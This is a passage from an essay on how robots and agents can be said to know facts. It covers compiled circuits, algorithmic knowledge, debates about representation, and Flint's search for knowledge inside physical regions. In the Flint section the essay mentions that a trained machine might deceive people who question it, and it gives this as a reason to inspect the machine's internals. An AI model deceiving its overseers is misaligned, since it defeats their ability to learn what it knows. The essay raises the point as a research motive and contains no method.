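The darkroom's light sensor and switch bit together carried a fact that neither carried alone. This follows from a property Rosenschein calls *spatial monotonicity*, which means that the information in two locations taken together is the intersection of the information in each. The update rule uses this property when it combines the meaning of the input with that of the old value.

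The property holds only if each value guarantees its content. It fails if values only make conditions probable, because a condition that is likely given the value at one location may be unlikely given the values at both.

If every location's value is true to its meaning, two locations can never contradict each other, because the actual situation lies in both sets. A contradiction therefore shows that some premise of the proof is false. The plan for a larger demonstration robot, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling also attached to their report, allowed for such contradictions. The robot was to handle cups, cans and ping-pong balls on a table, and a database would hold upper and lower bounds on their positions. At each tick the database would loosen its bounds to allow for movement, for example by the distance the robot's arm could have travelled at top speed, and it would tighten them when new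 information came in. But the planners wrote that the recognition component would sometimes err. If two entries had different colours but occupied the same space, and so had to be the same object, the database was to delete both.

That is sensible engineering, though the proof does not cover it. It catches only mistakes that conflict with something else in the database. A false entry about a cup would stay if nothing contradicted it.

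### Rex, Ruler and Gapps

Three programming languages put these ideas into practice. All of them do their symbolic work before the machine runs and produce a circuit.

Rex is the lowest level. *Rex Programmer's Manual* (Kaelbling and Wilson, 1988) describes it as a set of Lisp functions that define simple machines, with ways of combining them into complex ones. The result is a clocked digital circuit. Kaelbling (1987) pointed out in *Rex* that a Rex program could run on parallel hardware or serve as the design for a custom chip. Rex makes it easier to analyse what information each part of a circuit carries, but the programmer has to write the update rules herself.

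Ruler automates that step for perception. The programmer writes down what the inputs mean, what the internal locations should mean, and facts about the world, including some about what will be true at the next tick. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the 1994 survey page, quotes one such fact from Kaelbling's rain example: if the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out. With that fact, the wet-ground bit can have a memory, staying on after the rain stops provided another input guarantees that the sun is not out.

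For each location, the compiler looks for proofs of what must be true of it at the start and, given the current inputs and values, at the next tick. Each proof yields an expression for a value, and the compiler joins these expressions using the designer's combining rule. If it finds no proof about the start, it sets the valid bit to 0. More proofs can only make the circuit's values more specific, so the programmer can stop the compiler at any point and still have a correct circuit.

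Gapps deals with action. The programmer gives it a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and it produces a list of conditions, each paired with an action. The circuit tests the conditions and carries out the action for the first one that is true. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling 1988) describes a robot that must avoid crashing, get a block into room 3, and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. The robot normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it drops the lowest-priority goal and asks someone to move the block.

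Kaelbling shows that any action a Gapps program prescribes "leads to" the goal. For a goal the robot has yet to achieve, however, this means only that the action is consistent with achieving it eventually, so a robot could drive in circles for an hour and still satisfy the definition. She wanted to require actual progress but saw no good way to define it for every kind of task.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein also define goals in terms of information. They pick a fixed top-level goal N, for "Nirvana", and say that a state has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N. This makes subgoals easy to derive, because if p implies q and q implies N, then p implies N. They note that on this definition an impossible condition is always a goal, and set such trivial cases aside. But the problem also affects possible conditions, because "p implies N" is true whenever p is false. If the robot's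 state carries the information that the left drawer is shut, then "the left drawer is open" counts as one of its goals. The definition works for organising a program, but it is not a plausible account of wanting something.

### What ran on robots

The evidence from robots is better for Rex and Gapps than for Ruler. Kaelbling reported that programmers had used Rex on a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International, that the robot updated its state many times a second, and that Gapps had proved very useful for writing its navigation programs. Bonasso (1991), in *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control*, used an extended version of the two languages on two land robots and an undersea one. He reported that the robots performed their tasks robustly during normal changes in their surroundings. These reports are good evidence that the circuits were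 fast enough, but weaker evidence that their internal values were true, because a robot can often complete its task even when one of those values is false.

Rosenschein mentions several small examples of using Ruler to track objects and combine information about them. The 1990 report says the team tested its principles and tools in a real robotic domain, but the completed robot demonstration it describes was of Kaelbling's algorithms for learning by trial and error. The larger tabletop robot was still partly unbuilt. The people planning it wanted to write the recognition component in Rex and thought Ruler might suit some functions further along that would not need its ability to update a state, which was the purpose of the 1989 method.

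Vision was a harder obstacle. According to the same report, the team analysed several existing methods for recognising objects in images and came to understand their logic better, but the analysis did not show how to turn a description of a set of objects into a circuit that recognises them. The proof assumes truthful inputs, and for a robot with a camera, most of the difficulty is turning the image into an input with a useful meaning.

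### Whether tracking escapes the cost of inference

Rosenschein claims that the amount of computation needed to update a location so that it tracks the world is "entirely decoupled" from the amount needed for inference in the language that describes what the location tracks. This claim is the theoretical basis for saying that a machine can respond quickly and still have states with complicated meanings.

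The claim is right about when the inference happens. A compiler that takes all night to find a proof does not slow the robot, whose response time depends on how many gates a signal must pass through one after another. For some description languages the compiler's task is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always tell whether a proof exists. The circuit is still correct, because the compiler can stop and use the proofs it has found. Rosenschein did not want to rely on stopping early in practice, so he restricted Ruler to a simpler language resembling Prolog. Even then, a careless programmer could make the search unmanageable.

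A circuit two gates deep can compute any function from bits to bits, so every update can in principle take the same short time. But Rosenschein points out that such a circuit may need exponentially many gates, in which case the guarantee is "merely academic". Suppose a building has 30 doors and a bit should be 1 when an odd number of them are open. A two-level circuit of the usual kind needs a separate gate for each such combination of open doors, which is about 537 million gates. A five-level circuit needs only 29 gates, each comparing two signals. Most functions of 30 bits have no comparably small circuit, though, because there are vastly more functions than small circuits.

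Some natural facts seem to require very large circuits, whatever depth is allowed. Suppose a delivery robot's inputs give the distances between a set of addresses, and a bit should be 1 exactly when some route visits them all within a certain total distance. The inputs logically determine the answer, but nobody knows how to build a circuit that computes it without its size growing explosively with the number of addresses. The designer can keep the circuit small if she lets the bit stay at 0 for many sets of addresses that do have a short enough route. Compiling the inference in advance therefore guarantees only that it won't cause a delay. The machine may still need extra gates or miss some truths.

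Kaelbling made a similar objection to Marcel Schoppers's proposal to compute a "universal plan" in advance, with an action for every situation the robot might start from. She replied that such plans were too large for practical use. Two years later, she and Rosenschein wrote that the program Gapps produces can be thought of as a universal plan. A programmer who knows the task can write rules that keep the program small, but compiling in advance does not by itself make it small.

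The designer also has to foresee what the machine will need to track. The compiler starts from a list of locations and their meanings, and builds nothing for a fact that isn't on the list. If the age location holds [1, 23], it carries the information that Fred is at least 21. But if somebody later needs the robot to act differently towards people over 21, no wire leads from that value to the motors, and an engineer has to compile the circuit again. Fred's identity is also fixed in advance. If the machine is to learn only at run time whether it is dealing with Fred or Sam, its values must encode which person they are about. A machine that stores sentences with general rules can apply those rules to a new person, but it has to search to do so.

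Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, thought that traditional symbolic representations are in many cases inefficient and hard to keep correct, but that the theory also identifies cases in which they are preferable. A likely example is a task with an enormous number of possible combinations, only a few of which ever come up, because a circuit has to be built to handle all of them.

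For large planning problems, Kaelbling and Rosenschein move some of the search back to run time. A planner does a small, fixed amount of work at each tick, and until it finishes, its output means "no answer yet". The rest of the circuit keeps running, so the robot can still react to an emergency before the plan is ready. The planner also has to monitor the conditions on which its plan depends and restart if one becomes false. If the world changes too quickly, the planner may never finish, and the robot will only be able to react without a plan.

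## Testing whether an agent represents a fact

A compiled circuit can carry information about rain, parked cars or Fred's age without storing a sentence about any of them. Whether it also represents facts about them depends on what counts as a representation. Some theorists count only sentences that the agent stores or could derive. Others also count a map, a dial or a single bit, provided the agent uses it in the right way.

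### Stored and derivable sentences

Suppose a delivery robot's memory holds two sentences, "the parcel is in room 1 or room 2" and "the parcel is not in room 1". If only stored sentences count as knowledge, the robot does not know that the parcel is in room 2, even though this follows from the two sentences in one step. The interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, which Rosenschein contrasted with his own, also counts sentences that follow from the stored ones, so it says that the robot does know this.

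Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, formalized this idea by modelling an agent's beliefs as a theory in formal logic. The theory starts from a *base set* of particular facts and general rules, and an inference procedure adds what follows from them. In his example, an agent that believes that block B is on block C, and that a block with another block on it is not clear, can derive that C is not clear. The agent believes every sentence it can prove in this way, and knows those that are true.

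This definition distinguishes ignorance from disbelief. If the robot cannot prove that the parcel is in room 1, it may also be unable to prove that it isn't. The robot can also believe "the parcel is in room 1 or room 2" without believing either half.

Konolige objected to defining knowledge in terms of possible situations because such definitions make an agent know every consequence of what it knows, which no real agent has the resources to work out. The agents in his own 1980 work also drew every logical consequence of their base sets, because he left more realistic inference for later. In *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986), he gave each agent its own inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that logically follows.

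In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), Hector Levesque counted every logical consequence of an agent's explicit beliefs among its implicit beliefs. Explicit belief is narrower because he tested it against partial situations. Unlike a possible situation, a partial one may leave open whether the parcel is in room 1, or even support both answers. A partial situation that supports both "in room 1" and "not in room 1" but leaves room 2 open satisfies both of the robot's stored sentences without supporting "in room 2", so the robot does not explicitly believe that the parcel is in room 2.

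Four robots that store the same two sentences can therefore differ in what they believe:

| Sentence | Counts stored sentences only | Can eliminate alternatives, nothing else | Levesque's explicit belief | Draws every logical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is not in room 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The parcel is in room 1, 2 or 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| The parcel is in room 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
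| It is raining or it is not raining | no | no | no | yes |

A robot that has to fetch the parcel would do better with the elimination rule than with Levesque's explicit belief, but explicit belief is faster to check. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi consider a database whose sentences are all in a standard form, as lists of alternatives. The database can check for explicit consequences in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the sentences get longer, and whatever passes the check follows logically. No known method of checking for all logical consequences is fast in every case.

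Konolige wanted his model to predict agents' behaviour reasonably well, and wrote that he was not claiming that they actually represent the world in first-order sentences. A circuit without sentences could fit such a model, so finding out whether a machine contains a sentence requires examining its internals.

Konolige's definition of knowledge as true belief is also too broad. Suppose a fault writes "the parcel is in room 2" into the robot's memory, and the parcel happens to be there. By this definition the robot knows where the parcel is, although the fault could have written the same sentence if the parcel were elsewhere. A representational account needs a further condition on how the sentence got into memory. An obvious candidate is a reliable connection with the fact, which is all the correlational account requires for knowledge.

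### The factors of a large number

The main argument for these narrower notions of belief is that the correlational account implies *logical omniscience*. Because the account satisfies the S5 laws, an agent knows every necessary truth and every consequence of what it knows.

Suppose a register holds the number 8051, which is 83 times 97. In every possible situation in which the register holds 8051, it holds a number with the factors 83 and 97. The register therefore carries the fact that its number has those factors, even if the machine cannot divide. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, and the register could hold the 600-digit product. It would then carry the fact that its number has those two prime factors, even though no published method for ordinary computers would recover them in a practical length of time.

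Cryptographers rely on this difficulty. In some systems, anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but reading it efficiently requires a secret key such as the number's factors. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that an adversary who cannot factor a large number cannot be logically omniscient. Halpern, Moses and Vardi accept that an eavesdropper without the key has implicit knowledge of the message, since the encrypted text determines its content, but add that this knowledge would probably be of no practical use to him. Anyone who thinks the eavesdropper knows the message in the ordinary sense has to explain why the sender encrypted it.

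### Being able to compute the answer

Halpern and colleagues propose a notion of knowledge limited to what an agent can compute. They divide the agent's state into *local data*, d, and a *local algorithm*, A. The algorithm takes a sentence p and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know p, though p may still be true, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine the answer. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of p, written X(p), when A(p, d) = "Yes".

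The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state, because otherwise the test would be trivial. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "Yes" or a program that always answers "No" will be right. An agent that can run both still does not know the answer unless it knows which to run.

As defined, X(p) is a kind of belief, because a bad algorithm can answer "Yes" when p is false. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the agent's state carries p, and "No" only when it doesn't. So an agent that has algorithmic knowledge of p through a sound algorithm also passes the correlational test. A useless algorithm that always answers "?" is also sound.

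This definition allows two agents with the same information to differ in what they know. Two blackjack players may have seen the same cards, but the expert has a better method of working out what those cards imply for the next draw. Similarly, the secret key gives the recipient of an encrypted message an efficient algorithm for reading it, which an eavesdropper lacks.

Some useful algorithms make mistakes, including a standard test for whether a number is prime. Each trial of the test runs a calculation that starts from a random choice. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes a single trial with a probability of at most one in four, so its chance of passing ten independent trials is below one in a million. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to such randomised algorithms and treats their answers as evidence. When a number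 fails the test, the machine knows that the number has factors, even though the calculation need not find them.

The definition also needs a time limit, because a program that tries every possible divisor would, in principle, find the factors of any number. Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to finish within one *round*, the model's basic unit of activity, and let the modeller choose its length. If a machine takes a minute to factor a number, it has algorithmic knowledge of the factors when a round lasts an hour but not when a round lasts a second. For a robot, the deadline for acting suggests a length. The delivery robot, for example, has to work out that the parcel is in room 2 before it drives past the door. A modeller can also allow one inference per round, so that the robot lacks this knowledge in one round and has it in the next.

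Without restrictions on an agent's algorithm, almost nothing follows from the agent knowing something. For example, it could know "p and q" without knowing p. Halpern and Pucella proved in their study of omniscience that no laws specific to knowledge hold for unrestricted algorithms. This matters to a designer who wants to infer what one part of a machine knows from what other parts know.

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella has the agent derive what it knows from its observations by a stated set of rules. One of his examples is an attacker who intercepts messages. The attacker can split a compound message into its parts, and can decrypt a message only if he has the right key. If he intercepts a password encrypted with key 1, key 1 encrypted with key 2, and key 2 itself, he can derive key 1 and then the password. Without the third message, he could not derive the password, even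 if the messages he had intercepted completely determined it.

A specification may need both notions of knowledge. Pucella gives the example of requiring that one agent know that the attacker cannot compute the secret. The agent's knowledge is implicit, meaning that the attacker cannot compute the secret in any situation compatible with the agent's state. The attacker's knowledge depends on what he can derive.

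### Information and its extraction

A defender of the correlational account can reply that carrying information differs from extracting it, and that a designer needs the information first. If the darkroom controller has only a bright reading, no program can determine whether the door is open, however fast the processor. A sound algorithm can answer "Yes" only when the state carries the fact in question, so a designer can use the correlational test to find out when the controller needs another sensor rather than a faster computer.

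The defender can also apply the correlational test to a different part of the machine. Suppose a user types the product of two different primes into register x, and the machine finds the smaller prime and puts it in register y. Before the calculation, y is blank whatever x holds, so y carries no information about the factors. Afterwards, if y holds 83, then 83 is a factor of the number in x. The calculation has moved the information to a place where the rest of the machine can use it. The defender can detect this change with the test, without looking for a sentence in the machine.

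This works because the user could have typed a different number. Suppose instead that an engineer builds 8051 permanently into the machine. The machine's number is then divisible by 83 in every possible situation, so y carries that fact even while y is blank. Mathematical truths also hold in every possible situation, so on the correlational account every part of a machine already carries all of them, and a computer that spends a month proving a theorem gains no knowledge of it. Dretske's 1981 definition has the opposite defect, because it never allows a signal to carry a theorem.

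One remedy is to add *impossible worlds* to the list, such as a world in which 8051 is prime. Halpern and Pucella describe this as one of four ways to avoid logical omniscience. Since an impossible world need not obey logic, the theorist has to specify sentence by sentence what is true in it. The correlational account would then depend on sentences after all, although they would be in the theorist's description rather than the agent's memory.

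It is also unclear what designers mean by knowledge. In 1986 Fagin and colleagues defended the external notion because designers already reason with it. Two of those colleagues, Halpern and Vardi, later gave an example with Moses that suggests otherwise. Computer A sends a message to computer B repeatedly, and its designer wants it to stop once it knows that B has received the message. A then receives a message from computer C that C could not have sent unless B had already received A's message. A's state now carries the information that B has received it. But A will usually keep sending until B's acknowledgement arrives, because its program tests for that acknowledgement. When the designer says that A knows, she usually means that this test has succeeded.

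The correlational reply works well for facts about the surroundings if the designer tests the part that controls the action as well as the parts that receive the input. In this example, the bit that stops the sending does not yet carry the information from C. The reply fails for mathematical facts, because every part of the machine carries them from the start and so cannot gain them.

### Maps, dials and single bits

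An internal item can represent something without being a sentence. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may store a map as a grid in which each square stands for a patch of floor and holds a 1 if the robot has bumped into something there. Neighbouring squares stand for neighbouring patches, so relations among the parts of the map match relations among the things they stand for. Philosophers call this *structural correspondence*. Such a map is good for finding routes, but it cannot easily record that a chair is in either the kitchen or the hall.

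Correspondence alone does not show representation, because it is too easy to find. Someone could pair twenty screws in a drawer with twenty towns and call two screws "linked" whenever a road joins their towns. The screws would then match the road network perfectly, but they would not represent it, because nothing uses them to find a route.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore requires that a system use the correspondence to carry out a task. He discusses cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, that fire when the rat is at particular places. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to become active together. If the rat's brain uses these links between cells to work out routes, the links represent how the places lie in relation to one another. If the brain used each cell only to detect where the rat is now, the links would still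 match the layout but would not represent it. Shea also allows a system to use a plain correlation, so a single bit can represent something.

If an agent must use information to represent a fact, then information that does not affect its behavior is excluded. The corridor robot's battery voltage falls as the robot drives, so it carries some information about the distance since the last charge. If no circuit reads the voltage, that information does not affect where the robot goes. The obstacle register does, and an engineer can check this by forcing it to 1 in an empty corridor and seeing whether the robot stops. If it stops, the robot uses the register, but the test does not show what the register stands for, since a register that meant "low battery" might also stop the robot.

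### How a state can be wrong

Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. The information a state carries is never false, so a state can be wrong only if it also has an assigned meaning. The builder gave the corridor robot's register its meaning, but no builder decided what each state of an animal or a learning machine should mean.

Dretske proposed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give an internal state its meaning. Suppose a robot learns to brake while training in a windowless basement, where its sensor bit is 1 only when something blocks the path. The bit comes to control the brakes because it indicates an obstacle, and so it acquires the function of indicating one. If the owner moves the robot to a sunlit corridor, the bit keeps this function, and sunlight can make it misrepresent by setting it to 1 when the path is clear.

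The proposal helps less if the robot trains in the sunlit corridor from the beginning. A 1 never guarantees an obstacle there, so such a guarantee cannot be why the 1 came to control the brakes. At best, the 1 has the function of indicating an obstacle or sunlight, in which case a robot that brakes for sunlight is not making a mistake.

Ruth Millikan avoids this difficulty by looking at how a signal is used. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later papers, she argued that a signal stands for the condition that must hold for the response to it to serve its purpose. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for safety. Even if most of these alarms were false, the slap would still mean danger, because diving helps the beavers only when there is danger. On this view, the robot's 1 means that the path is blocked even if the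 robot trained in sunlight, because braking helps only when something is in the way. Millikan thus allows a state to represent a fact without coming close to carrying it.

It can still be hard to say exactly what a state represents. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer them downwards, away from the harmful oxygen near the surface. A bar magnet held above the water can lead them up into the oxygen, which kills them. In this case a bacterium's magnet is wrong if it represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, but right if it represents only the direction of the magnetic field, which no longer leads away from oxygen. Millikan prefers the first interpretation, because the bacterium needs to avoid oxygen and has no use for magnetism in itself. A learning robot raises the same problem, because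 its training may not settle whether a bit means "the path is blocked" or "there is a solid object within 30 centimetres".

Both proposals make representation depend on the past. Suppose an accident at a scrapyard produced an exact copy of the robot's circuit, which nobody had designed and which had learned nothing. On Dretske's and Millikan's views, the copy's register would at first represent nothing, even though the copy would stop for boxes just as the original does. The correlational test has the same result for both machines as long as the same constraints hold, because it does not depend on how a machine came to be the way it is.

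### The dispute over Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots could do without traditional representations. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) describes earlier mobile robots that built a model of their surroundings and then used it to plan. They were extremely slow, even with powerful off-board computers and specially arranged surroundings, and spent much of their time on perception and building the model. One of them, the Stanford CART, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun.

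Brooks proposed in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that a robot be built from separate activities that run in parallel. Each activity connects sensors directly to motors, without passing descriptions to a central model. He reported that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. This is good evidence that a robot can get around without a central model, but weaker evidence that it can do without internal items that stand for things. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks claimed only that complete models of the environment are unnecessary.

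In the same paper, Brooks counted Rosenschein and Kaelbling's work as part of his movement. He took it to show that an observer can legitimately speak of an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent handles no symbols while it runs. But in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach, the designer assigns every register a meaning, and the machine acts on the register's values. Such a register represents something by the tests of use and possible error, although it is not a sentence.

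In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh similarly noted that Brooks's own robots are full of wires whose signals vary with features of the world, such as edges. If that is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representations too. Kirsh thought the important question was whether robots need *concepts*. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise that an apple and a tin of paint share a property, and consider whether some other object has it. This requires internal states that combine systematically, as a subject combines with a predicate.

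Kirsh accepted that perception can control a surprising amount of behaviour without concepts. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can try a piece in a gap and see whether it fits. A correct piece never has to come out again, so the person doesn't need to plan ahead. Making tea for guests does require planning, because the person has to bring enough cups for people who may be in another room and arrange them on the tray so that the later items will fit and nothing will fall on the way. Taking advice is harder still for a robot that only responds to what it senses. Someone told that a friend has broken his legs, for example, will expect to see him on crutches and so can recognise him from a distance.

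Kirsh also doubted that such robots could transfer their skills. If a robot finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle, those cues will not help it pick up a coffee cup. It needs a description that fits both objects. A designer could instead supply a table matching every combination of shape, weight and texture with a grip, but Kirsh expected such a table to be enormous. His argument does not rule out working out these combinations in advance, though doing so would make the machine larger, as with a compiled circuit.

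Brooks's best reply was that a robot that has to act at once may not have time to search its memory. Kirsh admitted that nobody could settle this without knowing how long a particular creature takes to retrieve a memory. But he pointed out that people speaking choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, so at least some use of concepts is fast.

Vera and Simon defended symbols but defined them much more broadly, as patterns that a system can compare with other patterns and that designate something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. When light from a cat reaches a camera, it may produce the internal symbol CAT. The same symbol may appear when there is no cat, so their definition allows for error. The corridor robot's 1 is arguably a symbol by this definition, since the circuit distinguishes it from 0 and uses it to stop the motor. Much of their disagreement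 with Brooks is therefore about the word "symbol". Kirsh's question about which tasks need states that combine remains open whichever definition we use.

Kaelbling treated that question as an engineering choice. Her one-page abstract of 1993 mentions a program that schedules meetings, which is plausibly a case where she thought symbols preferable, though the abstract doesn't list those cases. Suppose the program serves 20 people and has to record which groups cannot meet on which weekdays. There are over a million possible groups, so a circuit with a separate bit for every group and day would need more than five million bits. A program that stores sentences needs only the few restrictions that people have sent in. For the corridor robot's obstacle, a single bit is better, because storing a sentence would mean adding it, finding it and deleting it each time somebody moved a box.

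## Cases where tracking a fact seems too little for knowing it

Many things, like the voltage of the corridor robot's battery, carry information that nothing responds to. If a picture hangs on a sunny wall for twenty years, the wallpaper behind it keeps its colour, and the dark rectangle then carries the information that something hung there. Few people would say that the wallpaper knows this. A defender of the correlational account can answer that it applies only to agents, and wallpaper isn't one. But a robot's plastic casing, which is part of the robot, also fades in the sun.

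### Looking for knowledge in a region of space

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) wanted to examine a machine's workings to find out what it had learned, an interest that came from AI safety. Training might unexpectedly teach a robot vacuum cleaner a great deal about how its owners behave, and questioning the machine would not reliably reveal this if it might deceive the questioner. His definition therefore had to apply to any region of physical space, without anyone first deciding which parts of the region were agents or computers. He tried four definitions over the following weeks and rejected them all.

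Under one definition, based on resemblance, a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does while a sailor draws the coastline on it. But the sailor could store the same map in a computer, whose memory cells look nothing like a coast. The correlational test handles this case. If each pattern in memory can occur with only one shape of coast, the pattern carries information about that shape, whatever code the computer uses. A snapshot of the computer cannot show this, because the test compares many possible situations.

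### Mutual information and the rock

Flint also tried *mutual information*, a standard measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. It depends on *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a quantity is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each value it can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The mutual information of X and Y is

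I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y are independent, the entropy of the pair is simply the sum of the other two, so the mutual information is 0.

Take the corridor robot in sunlight. Suppose something blocks the path half the time and the register is then always 1. When the path is clear, the sun sets the register to 1 half the time. The joint probabilities are:

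| | Register 1 | Register 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Path blocked | 1/2 | 0 |
| Path clear | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The path has an entropy of 1 bit. The register is 1 with probability 3/4, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. The pair has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The mutual information between the path and the register is therefore 1 + 0.81 − 1.5, or about 0.31 bits.

Now suppose a second robot works in a dark corridor with a poor sensor, which is wrong one time in ten whether the path is blocked or clear. The same calculation gives about 0.53 bits, more than the first robot has. But neither value of the second robot's register carries anything about the path, because each can occur with the path blocked or clear. The first robot's 0 does carry "the path is clear". The two measures differ because mutual information is an average, which can be high despite exceptions, while the correlational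 test allows none. A counterexample to mutual information therefore counts against the correlational account only if the state in question guarantees some fact.

Flint's counterexample is a rock in orbit around the Earth. Light reflected off the Earth strikes the rock and makes tiny changes to its surface, so the rock gains an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. Flint did not think this mutual information was knowledge.

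The rock may be a weaker example than it seems because, as one reader of the series pointed out, its marks also depend on everything else that affects the light. Let A be a bit that records something on Earth, let B be a random bit, and let C be 1 when A and B differ. C has no mutual information with A, because C is equally likely to be 1 whatever A is. Someone who knows B can work out A from C, but the rock has no separate record of B. If enough unknown influences act on the rock, its marks by themselves may guarantee very little about human affairs. This reply does not apply to the wallpaper, because its dark rectangle has few other plausible causes.

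The commenter duck_master took the opposite view and accepted that the rock knows. An atom-by-atom description of the rock contains this information, and someone who examined the rock for long enough could recover it. At the level of ordinary objects, the rock has only a rough composition and some large cracks, so it knows nothing about human affairs. In terms of K(x, p), the two descriptions are different choices of x, and the coarser one carries fewer facts.

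Flint agreed that someone could extract the information, but he wanted to know what a machine could act on. He used "knowledge" to mean something both informative and ready for action, and he admitted that this might stretch the word's usual sense.

### The recorder

In a computer's memory, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1 and many others as a 0. An engineer needs only the ones and zeros to predict which instruction the computer will carry out next. Flint calls such a grouping of detailed physical states a *digital abstraction layer* if the current group is enough to predict the next group. He next defined knowledge in terms of the mutual information between these groups and the detailed state of the world, so that stray marks on a rock would no longer count.

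A computer that merely records whatever its camera sees would then gain more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what she sees but learns from it how things work. The correlational test has the same result. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has stored a year of video, and a program works out from it that the family always has dinner at seven. The video already carried that fact, so deriving it adds nothing to what the machine as a whole carries. If the program then deletes the video to save space, the machine carries less than before. Yet Flint would worry much less about a vacuum cleaner that had recorded its owners than about one that had built a sophisticated model of their psychology.

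The defender can reply, as with the machine that found a prime factor, that we should test the part that controls the action. Before the program runs, the timer that starts the motor has the same setting no matter when the family eats. Afterwards it is set to half past seven because dinner is at seven, so the timer now carries a fact that only the video carried before. This is a good answer for an engineer with a wiring diagram, but Flint wanted a definition that would work before anyone had identified the parts that control the machine.

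Some of his readers tried to define usable information without mentioning control. duck_master suggested that a machine can act on a fact if it contains a simple enough representation of it. Recordings that the machine had scrambled beyond recovery would not qualify. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches cut in wood to record the moon's position each night are a very simple representation, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is far more useful, even when stored as a computer file.

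Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring how much an object shortens the shortest program that could produce the fact. She soon saw that this ignores how long the program takes to run. A program that tries every divisor is short but slow, so by her measure a 600-digit number would contain almost all the information about its two prime factors. A time limit, like the one Halpern and colleagues put on algorithmic knowledge, suits the problem better.

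### The ship that sinks

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its effect on what an agent does. He imagined a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it commits to one position, and its chances get worse if the satellite is anywhere else. Flint suggested that gaining knowledge might consist in this kind of commitment. He remarked that this is odd, because we usually think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible.

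He turned the idea into a test. A go-kart with a camera is entering a right-hand bend. We freeze the world, replace the bend with a left-hand one, and compare how well the go-kart drives with how well it would have driven if it had approached the left-hand bend normally. A go-kart that plans ahead does worse after the swap, because it has already begun to turn right. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course does equally badly either way. By this test, only the planner knew about the bend. If we give the other go-kart a hard disk and record everything its sensors detect, it drives exactly as before, so the recordings do not count as knowledge.

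The swap reveals only knowledge that takes time to build up. The corridor robot's register has no memory. If someone replaced a blocked corridor with a clear one, the register would change at once, and the robot would drive as well as if the corridor had always been clear. By Flint's test, the robot would know nothing about its path, even in the basement where its register is never wrong.

Flint gave up the definition because of a different case, in which a ship's crew makes an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depends on the map, but he thought it strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. The correlational test agrees with him about the ship, because a careful enough map carries information about the shape of the coast whether or not anyone looks at it, but disagrees with him about the recorder. The go-kart test agrees with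 him about the recorder but not about the ship.

A commenter called Pattern didn't find the case troubling, since a crew can acquire information and then lose it by drowning. Flint replied that the definition implies the ship never had any knowledge to lose. He also thought the issue mattered in practice, because if his vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, he would want to find out before it acted on the model.

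Two other comments suggest a middle position between the tests. Charlie Steiner thought that people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone nearby to be able to read it. He added that nobody could predict this from the map's atoms alone, without considering who might come across it. John Wentworth offered a model from economics in which an agent chooses an action for every possible situation, subject to constraints that include a lack of information. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike, unless someone gives him a paper with a different symbol for each kind.

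A further comment on the series combined these ideas. A map makes the coastline accessible to a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coastline by looking only at the map. The sunken map was accessible while the ship was afloat, since the helmsman could have steered by it. Ten thousand hours of video of the same coast would be much less accessible, because he could not steer by it until he had watched it and worked out where the rocks were. The marks on Flint's rock are not accessible to anyone alive.

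Accessibility therefore gives the expected answer for the ship, the recorder and the rock, which none of Flint's four definitions does. But it depends on what we mean by saying that an agent *could* use something. The map on the seabed is still accessible if we imagine a diver, and the comment gives no rule for which imagined circumstances count. For machines, a deadline helps. If the robot must choose a direction within a second, we can ask which of its stored data could affect the choice in that time.

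### A thermometer in the skull

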